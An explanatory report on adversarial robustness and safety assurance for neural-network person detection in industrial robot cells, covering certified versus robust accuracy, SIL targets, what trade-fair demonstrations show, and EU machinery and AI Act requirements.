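# Adversarial robustness in safety-critical industrial systems: from demonstration to assured deployment

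## What robustness and safety assurance each mean

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a machine, plant, aircraft or train is safe enough for a stated use. Both matter when a company wants to use a neural network for a job in which a mistake can injure people, such as detecting a worker beside a robot. Researchers in machine learning and computer security have studied robustness mostly since the early 2010s. Safety assurance comes from an older engineering tradition that dealt first with hardware and later with software. The two fields use some of the same words to mean different things, and "certified" causes the most confusion.

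A hypothetical robot cell shows how the terms apply. A robot arm works behind a fence with one opening. A camera watches the opening and sends images of 224 by 224 pixels to a neural network, which classifies each image as "person" or "empty". When the network outputs "person", a controller stops the arm. The cell runs day and night, and people enter it ten times a day.

### Neural networks and adversarial examples

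A neural network takes an image as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values for each pixel, or 150,528 in all. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers (the weights, which are set during training), adds some constants and applies a simple rule such as replacing every negative result with zero. For an input x, the last layer produces one score for each possible class, written F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on, and the network's answer f(x) is the class with the highest score. If an image from the robot cell scores 4.1 for "person" and 2.3 for "empty", the answer is "person" with a margin of 1.8. Any change to the image that removes this margin can change the answer.

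An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that the network gives a wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to security research. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by altering its input, and they wrote the search for that alteration as a minimisation problem. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Their partial explanation was that each layer can amplify a difference in its input. They calculated very large limits for this amplification, so two images that look identical to a person can get very different scores.

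Measuring an attack on a network, or a defense of it, requires first defining the perturbation set, the exact set of input changes against which someone claims robustness. A common choice allows each pixel value to change by at most a small amount, ε. The attacker then looks for an image within the set that changes the network's answer. A threat model also includes what the attacker knows, can change and wants.

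These sets are too large for anyone to test every image. Suppose brightness in the robot cell's images runs from 0 to 255 and each value may change by at most one step. No one would see the difference, yet the set holds about 3 to the power of 150,528 images, a number with more than 71,000 digits. Attackers therefore search the set with algorithms, and defenders either run the same searches or try to prove that it contains no harmful image.

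Ordinary camera noise can fall inside the same set, but most small random changes leave the network's answer unchanged. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A network can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail against the first competent attack. According to the same tutorial, the mathematics doesn't require an attacker, and "attack" is shorthand for the worst case.

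The separation is not perfect. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, warns that hardware faults or noise already present in a system can also shift a model's output noticeably. An attacker also does not need a wired connection to the camera. The same document describes attacks that use stickers on physical objects. In the robot cell, the equivalent might be a printed pattern on a jacket. The document also describes attacks that require no knowledge of the model's internals. An adversarial example made for one network often works on another.

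### Two scores for robustness

A network is robust at a particular input if it gives the same answer for that input and for every member of the perturbation set. Researchers want to know the share of inputs on which the network is both correct and robust. Computing this share exactly is usually infeasible for a network of useful size, so they bound it from above and below.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It tends to overestimate robustness, because a better attack may succeed where this one failed. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof covers the whole perturbation set. It tends to underestimate robustness, because a proof method can fail on a robust image. *Lipschitz Thinking* uses "robust accuracy" for the unknown true value between these two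 measures, so the term can mislead readers who compare papers.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy against a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, and certified accuracy. On the same images and perturbation set, accuracy under attack cannot be lower than certified accuracy. Suppose the engineers of the robot cell test 1,000 images that each show a person. The network recognises the person in 985 images and still does so under attack in 900, and its robustness can be proved for 700. The network is therefore both right and robust on 700 to 900 of the images. For the 200 images in between, the attack found no failure, but the proof method could not rule one out.

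A robustness certificate proves that the network's answer for a single image is stable, not that it is correct. If the network mistakes a crouching worker for an empty floor, a certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy counts only certified answers that are also correct, but it can be measured only on labeled test images, and nobody labels the images in the running cell.

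A robustness certificate also differs from industrial certification, which is formal approval of a product by an authority or an accredited body. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) see a security risk in the expectations that "guaranteed" robustness creates among users. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, observes that machine-learning research often equates safety with robustness to altered inputs, and that many of its threat models are narrow and artificial. Research on vision systems often restricts attacks to small, bounded changes in pixel values, while practical disturbances come from rain, fog or changes that people make to the scene. A worker who walks into the robot cell hidden behind a large cardboard box changes thousands of pixels by much more than one brightness step, so a certificate for one-step changes does not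 cover that situation.

### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

Safety engineers start with a possible injury and work back to its causes. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is their general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. In its vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards document repeats, a hazard is a potential source of harm (in the robot cell, the moving arm), and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk.

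A safety function is meant to bring a system to a safe state or keep it there. Here, the function is to stop the arm when a person enters. It includes the camera, the network, the computer that runs the network, the controller and the switches that cut the power. If the switches stick, the function fails even if the network works perfectly.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The level sets how reliable the function must be and how rigorously its makers must develop it. For a function needed no more than once a year, the standard uses the probability that it fails when needed. People enter the robot cell ten times a day, so the measure here is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. *Concepts and Requirements*, teaching material by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the bands for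 each level. The right-hand column is this report's conversion of those bands into years of continuous running.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

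The robot cell requires SIL 2, so its stop function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. A dangerous failure is one in which the arm keeps moving even though someone has entered the cell. An unnecessary stop loses production time but does not count as a dangerous failure.

Engineers distinguish between random and systematic failures. Random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out or radiation flipping a bit in memory, occur at unpredictable times and follow a probability distribution. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can remove that cause. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Replacing the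 computer with an identical new one would fix a failure caused by a worn-out part, but this program would fail again in the same circumstances.

Engineers can add up the rates of random failures. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reproduces a Siemens calculation for a conventional emergency stop. The button and its wiring contribute about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The safety controller contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹, with 2 × 10⁻⁹ from the processor, 1 × 10⁻⁹ from the input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ from the output module. The total is less than one per cent of the rate SIL 2 allows, before counting the switches that cut the power.

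The sum includes no comparable figure for software. Lundteigen and Rausand present the SIL bands as targets for random hardware failures and explain that a reliability figure alone would not suffice for a system that depends heavily on software. Developers instead address programming errors through rigorous development, choosing techniques for specification, design, programming and testing from the standard's checklists. A system must meet the hardware, software and systematic requirements separately before anyone can claim the level. Similarly, according to Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, the prevailing guidelines for aircraft software intentionally avoid failure probabilities and require more development rigour as the possible consequences grow worse.

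### Where a trained network fits

Much of the robot cell's vision system fits this scheme. The computer is hardware with failure rates, and the program that carries out the multiplications is software that people can develop rigorously. The weights fit less well, because no engineer wrote down what each one should do. The training data take the place of a specification, so the usual methods for checking software lack the written specification they depend on.

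Some researchers hold that the network is still software. After training, the same image always produces the same answer, so they treat a wrong answer as a systematic failure. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the road-vehicle safety standard, concludes that a fault in a learned component can only appear as an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures also take that form, and the study finds no need for a different kind of failure analysis. Khlaaf objects more strongly to borrowing from hardware, because methods that assume random failures will not uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures.

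Other papers argue for quantitative assurance. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) accepts that standards set no probabilistic targets for software, but notes that the targets apply to the safety function as a whole. Systematic faults add to the real failure rate even when they are not counted, and some are likely to remain in a component built from data. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) goes further and proposes limits for each SIL, taken from a specification for safety-related sensors. For SIL 3, the required performance is 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which allows 25 dangerous outputs in a billion.

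Pai shows how a network can be fully deterministic and still have a failure probability. The chance lies in the inputs. List every possible input x with the probability Pr(x) that it occurs in use, and add up the probabilities of those that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over all x for which f(x) is incorrect.

Suppose the robot cell's network fails only on people in dark coats who stand in front of a dark cabinet, and that one entry in a million meets these conditions. The failure probability is then one in a million per entry. If the factory issues dark coats in winter, the probability rises even though the network's weights have not changed.

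This definition is sound, and it answers the objection that only random hardware can have a failure rate. Development must still be rigorous, and the calculated failure probability is only as accurate as the knowledge of Pr(x). The definition is least suited to deliberate attack. An adversarial example may be so unlikely in ordinary use that it adds almost nothing to the sum, but a person who knows of it can produce it at will. Its probability then depends on that person's motives and access, which cannot be determined from any set of test images.

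The standards have not settled the matter. The Bureau of Indian Standards document classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards can cover it. It describes deep learning models as likely to need at least some extra requirements, and some technology as having no known adequate method. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1 allows engineers to apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs any of these technologies, which leaves open what a SIL would mean for the weights. The draft also requires engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis, but refers to other standards for the security measures.

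How much an attack matters to safety depends on who could carry it out and who it would harm. According to the technical report, leaving out protection is appropriate in some cases if the attackers could harm only themselves. A worker who fools the robot cell's camera by wearing a patterned jacket mainly endangers themselves, but someone who sticks the same pattern on a colleague's back endangers the colleague.

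A robustness researcher inspecting the cell will ask whether it withstands a given attack, while a safety assessor will ask for evidence that it is safe enough in this use. A robust accuracy of 90 per cent answers only the researcher's question. The cell's limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours, but the accuracy was measured on 1,000 chosen images and does not account for hours of operation or entries into the cell.

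## What a trade-fair or laboratory demonstration shows

Companies often first see an AI safety component at a trade fair or in a laboratory, where its makers run it on a task they have prepared. This demonstration shows that the component worked on that occasion. How much more a visitor can infer depends on what the makers varied and measured.

### Guarantees, stop signs and a shaking camera

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) exhibited work from CERTAIN, its centre for trusted AI, at the industrial fair Hannover Messe in spring 2025. DFKI's announcement, *CERTAIN*, said the centre would pay special attention to safety-critical applications and described four kinds of guarantee. "Guarantees by design" meant building verifiable safety and fairness into a system from the outset, and "guarantees by tools" meant systematically testing its reliability and robustness.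 "Insight" meant simulating and visualising how a system decides, and "interaction" meant using human feedback during development.

The exhibits were narrower. CERTAIN reported afterwards that it had shown content checkers for training data, tests of whether the output of generative AI was admissible, visualisations of decisions, and an interface for changing parameters and recalculating a model's predictions. Its description of the testing tools mentioned robustness, but the exhibit under that heading checked the content of generated output, not whether a camera network withstands an altered image. CERTAIN published no error rates and named no attack or perturbation set. It also calls the four guarantees "core technical objectives", which is more accurate. Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness covers only a stated set of changes to the input.

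Demonstrations of adversarial attacks often use a stop sign. The Lamarr Institute's *Priority for safe Machine Learning*, an undated blog post by Luise Weickhmann, describes how a team trained a classifier on a public collection of German traffic-sign images and attacked it with a program called HopSkipJump. The program submits altered images and uses only the classifier's answers to search for the smallest change that still causes an error. It found a barely visible change that made the classifier label a stop sign as a priority-road sign. The team then added adversarial examples made with a second program, DeepFool, to the training data and ran HopSkipJump again. This time the changes did not alter the classifier's answer.

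The successful attack is much stronger evidence than the successful defense. A single altered image shows that the original network has a weakness, but a failed attack on the retrained network shows little unless readers know how many queries the program could make and how large a change it could use. The post gives neither figure. It also omits a success rate over many signs and the retrained network's accuracy on unaltered ones. HopSkipJump adjusted its changes to the retrained network, but the team reports no attack designed to defeat this particular defense, which is a much harder test.

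All the signs in that experiment were digital files. On a road, an attacker has to alter a physical object, and a car sees it from changing distances in many successive frames. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems, whereas earlier studies had generally used only academic models. The attacks succeeded much less often than expected overall, although one function failed every time. The researchers suspect that memory explains much of the difference. Many commercial systems retain a sign once they have detected it, so hiding it for a few frames achieves nothing. An attack on a network alone can therefore greatly overstate the danger to a complete vehicle or predict it correctly, so engineers have to test the vehicle as well.

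Other exhibits deal with unintended disturbances. At Hannover Messe 2025, the Fraunhofer Institute for Structural Durability and System Reliability (LBF) presented a test environment for image recognition with a vibrating camera. *Development methods and technology transfer* explains that a network may misclassify images in use if developers ignore vibration during training. Engineers can also use the equipment to generate training data. In its press release *HM25*, the institute went further and claimed that the environment ensures reliability even under strong vibration. The article gives no range of vibration and no error rate, so a visitor could not tell whether the claim would hold for a camera mounted beside a moving robot arm. Reliability under vibration also does not establish robustness against an attacker, who would search for the network's weak points.

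Exhibits about adversarial examples themselves are harder to find. Julian Bültemeier of inIT, an industrial IT institute at OWL University of Applied Sciences, presented one called "Semantic Adversarials" at a public science event in Bielefeld on 11 October 2025. Small changes in an image's colour or saturation caused a network to misinterpret an object that looked unchanged to visitors. The demonstration made a real weakness easy to grasp, but inIT's account does not include the share of images on which the changes fooled the network.

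Industrial fairs have also featured other kinds of attack. Hannover Messe's *We Can Manipulate Any AI* (2025) reports a talk at the EMO trade fair by Mirko Ross, founder of the security company asvin, who said, "There is no AI system we cannot force to do what we want." Ross described a project with the machine maker TRUMPF that protects a laser-cutting model from theft by adding noise only authorised users can decode, so a thief gets useless cutting parameters. For Hannover Messe 2026, DFKI described a demonstrator that detects brief, deliberate disruptions of a device's power supply, which attackers use to bypass its security checks. Both projects address real security problems, but neither would help the robot cell's network recognise a worker in a patterned jacket.

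### Person detection beside robots

Exhibits from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) come closest to the robot cell. For SPS, the automation fair in Nuremberg on 24–26 November 2026, Fraunhofer IKS (2026) announced a person-detection application for more flexible robots and methods for recognising people and objects reliably under difficult conditions. The announcement does not define those conditions or state how often detection may fail.

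Fraunhofer IKS had already developed a prototype of this kind with a sister institute. Its *PROTECT* describes a camera system that distinguishes people from automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that carry parts around a factory. The robot runs at full speed in zone 1, slows if the system detects a person in zone 2, and stops if a person is in zone 3. It does not slow down for a vehicle.

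Ignoring vehicles saves production time but creates a new kind of dangerous failure. If the network misclassifies a person as a vehicle, the arm keeps moving, whereas a simple light barrier would stop it for either. PROTECT therefore adds conventional motion detection, without AI, to catch people who are hidden or whose protective clothing the network does not recognise. If any movement stopped the arm, every passing vehicle would too, so the system presumably needs a rule for when the network can override the motion detector. A safety assessor would need to see that rule and know how often it fails, but the project description covers neither.

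Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection*, a page for potential customers, advertises "demonstrably assured AI deployment" and systems "on their way to certification" but states no failure rate or SIL. The institute's *Simplicity meets efficiency*, written for the Automatica fair in Munich in June 2025, reports an error rate of 0 per cent "in various applications". That figure is for product quality inspection, although the same exhibit also covered person detection. The institute did not give the number of trials. Its inspection system also sends critical cases to human experts, so the error rate means little without the share of cases that the experts decided.

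The institute's researchers are more cautious in their technical writing. An older Fraunhofer IKS information sheet, *Dependable Person Detection*, acknowledges that detection can degrade or fail completely when a person is partly hidden or in an unusual posture. The institute's white paper *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a development process that runs from safety requirements and data collection to performance evaluation and measures against the remaining errors. It also states that technical and legislative challenges still prevent the deployment of AI in safety-critical environments.

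Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces certification to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, for an AI camera sensor that stops a machine when a person enters a critical zone. A buyer can check this claim, unlike a general promise of reliability, by asking for the certificate and reading its conditions. Even if the claim is correct, SIL 1 falls short of the SIL 2 that the robot cell requires, and a SIL alone does not show how the sensor responds to an adversarial pattern.

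### From a successful showing to assurance

Suppose the makers of the robot cell take it to a trade fair. A volunteer wears a jacket with a printed pattern that fooled an earlier version of the network. Over three days the volunteer walks through the opening 200 times, and the arm stops every time. Visitors would reasonably be impressed, but a safety assessor could use very little of this result.

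The robot cell's makers chose the volunteer, jacket and lighting for the demonstration. They had probably rehearsed in similar conditions and fixed whatever went wrong. The factory will also have night shifts, steam, workers carrying boxes and perhaps a dark cabinet behind the opening. At Hannover Messe 2024, the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) exhibited a tool for this problem. In Fraunhofer IAIS's *Solutions for efficient and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Maximilian Poretschkin explains that companies moving from prototype to series production need systematic tests to find weaknesses that the prototype did not reveal. The institute's method describes possible inputs by meaningful parameters and looks for combinations that cause errors. For the robot cell, these parameters might include posture, clothing, brightness and distance, and the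 fair demonstration covered one or two values of each.

The pattern on the jacket also stayed the same for all three days. A real attacker who saw it fail would change it, and one who knew how the makers had retrained the network could design a new pattern to get past that defense.

Two hundred independent trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. With ten entries a day, a rate just below that would mean a dangerous failure about once a week. The 200 successes at the fair are weaker evidence because the trials were not independent and largely repeated one test, with the same person walking the same route in the same jacket.

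Exhibitors often run a network on a powerful desktop computer, while the product runs it on a smaller one inside the machine. To make it fit, engineers may store the network's weights with fewer digits, which can change outputs near the boundary between "person" and "empty". The smaller computer may also be slower. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in a quarter of a second, so a correct output that arrives that late may not prevent an injury.

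Even if the system scored perfectly, the assessor would have no target to compare the score with. The claim that "the system detects people" leaves out where the person must be, how quickly the arm must stop and how often it may fail to do so. The makers also ran the test, counted the results and decided what to publish, and no independent observer was present during set-up to record any failures.

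### What demonstrations are good for

A demonstration can show that a design is feasible. Before anyone calculates a failure rate for a design like PROTECT, its developers need to know whether the camera, network, motion detector and speed control can work together. An afternoon of running the assembled equipment could also reveal faults that separate tests, such as running the network on stored images, would miss. In the robot cell, for example, the camera might drop frames whenever the arm's motor starts, or the controller might use an old result after the network's computer restarts.

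Demonstrations also bring together people whose cooperation a product will need. At the German Aerospace Center's exhibition in December 2025, twelve institutes gave live demonstrations and discussed possible collaborations with companies (DLR, 2025). At the end of 2025, the PROTECT team presented its project in a workshop for machine builders, robotics and sensor specialists, and representatives of TÜV, the German testing and certification organisations. Fraunhofer IKS wanted their feedback because the safety of AI components "remains an open issue". If an assessor objects to a design at this stage, its developers can avoid spending years on evidence that would be rejected.

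Fraunhofer LBF used a second exhibit at Hannover Messe 2025 to show how far a showpiece is from a product. It displayed an adjustable bearing at several stages, from a first proof of concept through a "communication prototype" to a solution ready for licensing. Similar labels would make many AI exhibits easier to judge.

### Questions for an exhibitor

A visitor can learn a lot from a short conversation. The answers below are invented for the robot cell. A sufficient answer gives the buyer something specific to check, though it may also show that the product is unsuitable.

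| Question | Sufficient answer | Insufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| What must the safety function do, and how often may it fail? | "It must stop the arm within 300 milliseconds of a person entering. The target is SIL 2, less than one dangerous failure in a million hours." | "It detects people very reliably." |
| Which changes to the input did you test? | "Printed patterns up to 30 centimetres wide, at distances of 1 to 5 metres and in light from 50 to 1,000 lux. We haven't tested steam." | "All the common attacks and difficult conditions." |
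| Who attacked the system, and what did they know? | "An outside team had the weights, a description of our defense and six weeks. This report lists the attacks that worked." | "We trained it on adversarial examples, and the attack no longer works." |
| How many trials did you run, and how much did they differ? | "We recorded 12,000 entries by 150 people at four factories. The system missed three, and you can see the recordings." | "We had a 0 per cent error rate." |
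| Did you test the hardware and software that you sell? | "Yes, with the same camera, computer and software version. The longest delay before the stop signal was 180 milliseconds." | "This computer is faster, but the network is the same." |
| What protects people when the network is wrong? | "A separate safety scanner can stop the arm by itself. We tested it with the network forced to answer 'empty'." | "The network also reports how confident it is." |
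| Who checked your evidence independently? | "This testing body assessed the whole sensor. Here is the certificate, including the uses it excludes." | "We work closely with TÜV." |
| Which changes would make your results invalid? | "A new lens, retraining or light below 50 lux. The system stops the arm if the light is too low, and we repeat these tests after retraining." | "It keeps learning, so it will adapt to your factory." |

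## Evidence required for factory machinery and process plant

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, lets the makers of the robot cell show it at a trade fair before it meets any legal safety requirement, if a visible sign states that it does not comply and is not yet for sale. The exhibitor must also protect people during the demonstration. The regulation does not cover machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in a laboratory. Neither exception applies once the makers sell the cell in the European Union or put it to work in their own factory.

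### Finding the applicable law

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Its "essential health and safety requirements" are mandatory but general, and technical standards supply the detail. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has recognised for this purpose, the machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Using such a standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who chooses another solution has to show in the technical documentation that it meets the requirements.

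For most machines, the manufacturer does the assessment alone, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. For some categories, a notified body must take part. This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The manufacturer remains responsible in both cases.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a separate law with its own requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk because of where it is used. The category that matters most for plant operators covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (reproduced in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, Gorenflos López, 2025,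 slides from the German machinery association VDMA).

| Job of the network | Law with AI-specific requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a factory machine when a person approaches | Machinery Regulation, once the European Commission has amended it | By 2 August 2028 |
| Protect people from pressure equipment or from equipment used in explosive atmospheres, where the product needs third-party assessment | AI Act, together with the law on that product | 2 August 2028 |
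| Act as a safety component in running a water, gas, heating or electricity supply | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

The potential for a deadly accident does not by itself put a chemical plant in the Act's infrastructure category. A network that helps to shut down a reactor might be high-risk as part of a regulated product, or it might fall outside the Act's requirements and be subject only to the general rules on major accidents and workplace safety. Engineers have to classify each safety function because one site can contain all three cases in the table.

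### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain them throughout the system's life. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name. They must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions.

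Robustness in this article means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. One accepted way to achieve it is redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. The article covers adversarial examples separately, under cybersecurity, so a machine-learning researcher who reads only the paragraph on robustness will miss the duty that applies. That duty requires a provider to protect the system against unauthorised people who try to alter its use, output or performance. The attacks listed include inputs designed to make a model err, poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality.

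That duty requires providers to take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", but the article specifies no perturbation set, list of attacks or minimum score, so a robust accuracy of 90 per cent does not by itself establish compliance or breach. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, and the Commission's request to the standards bodies lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. In September 2025 the official plan was to finish most of these standards between July and December 2026, but Gorenflos López expected most to take at least another twelve months.

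### How machinery left the Act

The European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", mainly because the standards were delayed. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as energy supply to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is convenient to work from because it marks the changes in colour.

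The Omnibus went further for machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. For Section B products, only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some final articles apply directly, so Article 15 does not. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed legislation that the Commission drafts and that Parliament or the member states can block. These acts must reflect the Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

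The legislators wanted to prevent double regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a person-detecting camera could otherwise have been assessed once as an AI system and again as part of the machine. Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, and its press release, *AI Act* (2026), promised "No overlapping rules for machinery product safety". The outcome, which exempted only machinery out of twelve sectors, was also a political bargain. According to Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), Parliament's negotiators had sought to exempt every regulated product sector, most member states resisted, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied other governments directly.

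The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe that the move leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards until the delegated act arrives. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI should trigger the emergency brake but fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Manufacturers may follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but the confederation argues that standards can only explain how to meet legal requirements, not create them.

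The dates alone do not support the objection, because machinery has the same deadline as pressure equipment. The Act's rules for AI in products were originally due in August 2027, and the Omnibus delayed them by a year for every sector. But if the Commission is late, Article 15 will start to apply to pressure equipment automatically, while nothing equivalent will apply to machinery. Manufacturers also have to design products now for requirements that nobody has written.

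The legislators could have avoided duplication without this risk by treating machinery like the sectors that stayed in Section A. For those sectors, the same Omnibus lets the Commission switch off individual AI Act requirements wherever the product law already gives equal protection, and the Commission must specify those cases by August 2027. The legislators' argument for a single assessment is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why they removed the old requirements before the new ones existed.

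The confederation also fears a narrower definition of "safety component". The adopted definition covers any component that is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people. It therefore includes the forklift's emergency braking, and only a further change to the definition could exclude it.

### Malicious interference with a machine

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation already requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation", as far as is appropriate to the circumstances and risks. On a plain reading, these influences include a pattern that someone sticks on a colleague's back, because it reaches the controller through the camera and the wording does not restrict attempts to a data connection. Researchers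 and trade-fair exhibitors have demonstrated such attacks in public for years, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that the general method was unforeseeable.

The worker who wears the pattern to fool the camera is harder to classify as a "third party", but the manufacturer's duty to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse covers that case. The regulation defines such misuse as unintended use that may result from readily predictable human behaviour, and workers who tire of unnecessary stops have a predictable motive to defeat the sensor.

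Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device to the machine not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which compliance depends and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration. For the robot cell, the protected data include the network weights file, and the machine should record evidence if an attacker swaps it. An attack with a printed pattern changes no software, so full compliance with section 1.1.9 does not improve the network's adversarial robustness.

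Several other requirements in section 1.2.1 bear on the network:

- Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command.
- A log of interventions and of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.
- In machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that are designed for some autonomy, data on the safety-related decisions of software must remain available for one year.

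Taken literally, the requirement about errors would exclude any network that ever misses a person. The annex recognises that the state of the art may not allow manufacturers to meet every objective, in which case they must come as close as possible, but it sets no permitted failure rate. The one-year record would address part of the unions' forklift complaint, but under this provision only national authorities can demand it, and only to check conformity, so the driver and the safety representative have no right to it.

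Guidance is still incomplete. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which tracks the Commission's official guide, reports that on 5 November 2026 the Commission's machinery expert group endorsed a chapter on corruption and control systems. The official guide is not legally binding. EN 50742, a harmonised standard on the same requirements, was due for publication in October 2026, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Many position papers had called for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions, but the Commission replied that it did not foresee one.

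### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The regulation requires third-party assessment for safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and for such systems built into a machine. It does not define "self-evolving". Specialists disagree about whether the term covers the robot cell's network, which learned from data but whose weights have not changed since training ended.

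*Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), a presentation from the Austrian metal technology industry association Metalltechnische Industrie, states that fully trained AI is not covered. It relies on recital 55, part of the explanatory preamble, which exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to execute certain automated functions. The testing company Intertek interprets "self-evolving behaviour" more broadly. Its *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* bases the classification on a system's inherent adaptability, regardless of when the learning took place. Intertek (2025) includes pre-trained classifiers and even "frozen" reinforcement learning, because it considers the evolution to have happened during training and to show in operation. Each organisation benefits from its own reading, since Intertek sells assessments and the Austrian association represents companies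 that would have to pay for them.

The regulation's wording gives some support to both readings. Its rules on risk assessment refer to hazards that may arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests change after sale and favours the narrow reading. Intertek's argument would also apply to conventional software, which changes during development too. On the other hand, recital 55 exempts only software that meets both of its conditions, and nobody programmed the robot cell's network, in the ordinary sense, to execute a defined function. The European Union legislators justify the stricter treatment in recital 54 by citing data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. Freezing the weights does not remove the data dependency or the opacity.

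Gorenflos López places the two descriptions at opposite ends of a scale, with many gradations between them, and suggests that the official guide might resolve the question. By October 2026 the guide's editorial group had not fully approved its draft on AI safety functions. Even if the group agreed on a text, the courts would still decide the final interpretation.

How much the answer matters depends on how the makers sell the network. The table applies the regulation's categories to the robot cell.

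| Product | If a frozen network counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and network sold separately as a device for detecting people | A notified body must assess it | The makers may assess it themselves only if they follow harmonised standards for this type of device that cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body must |
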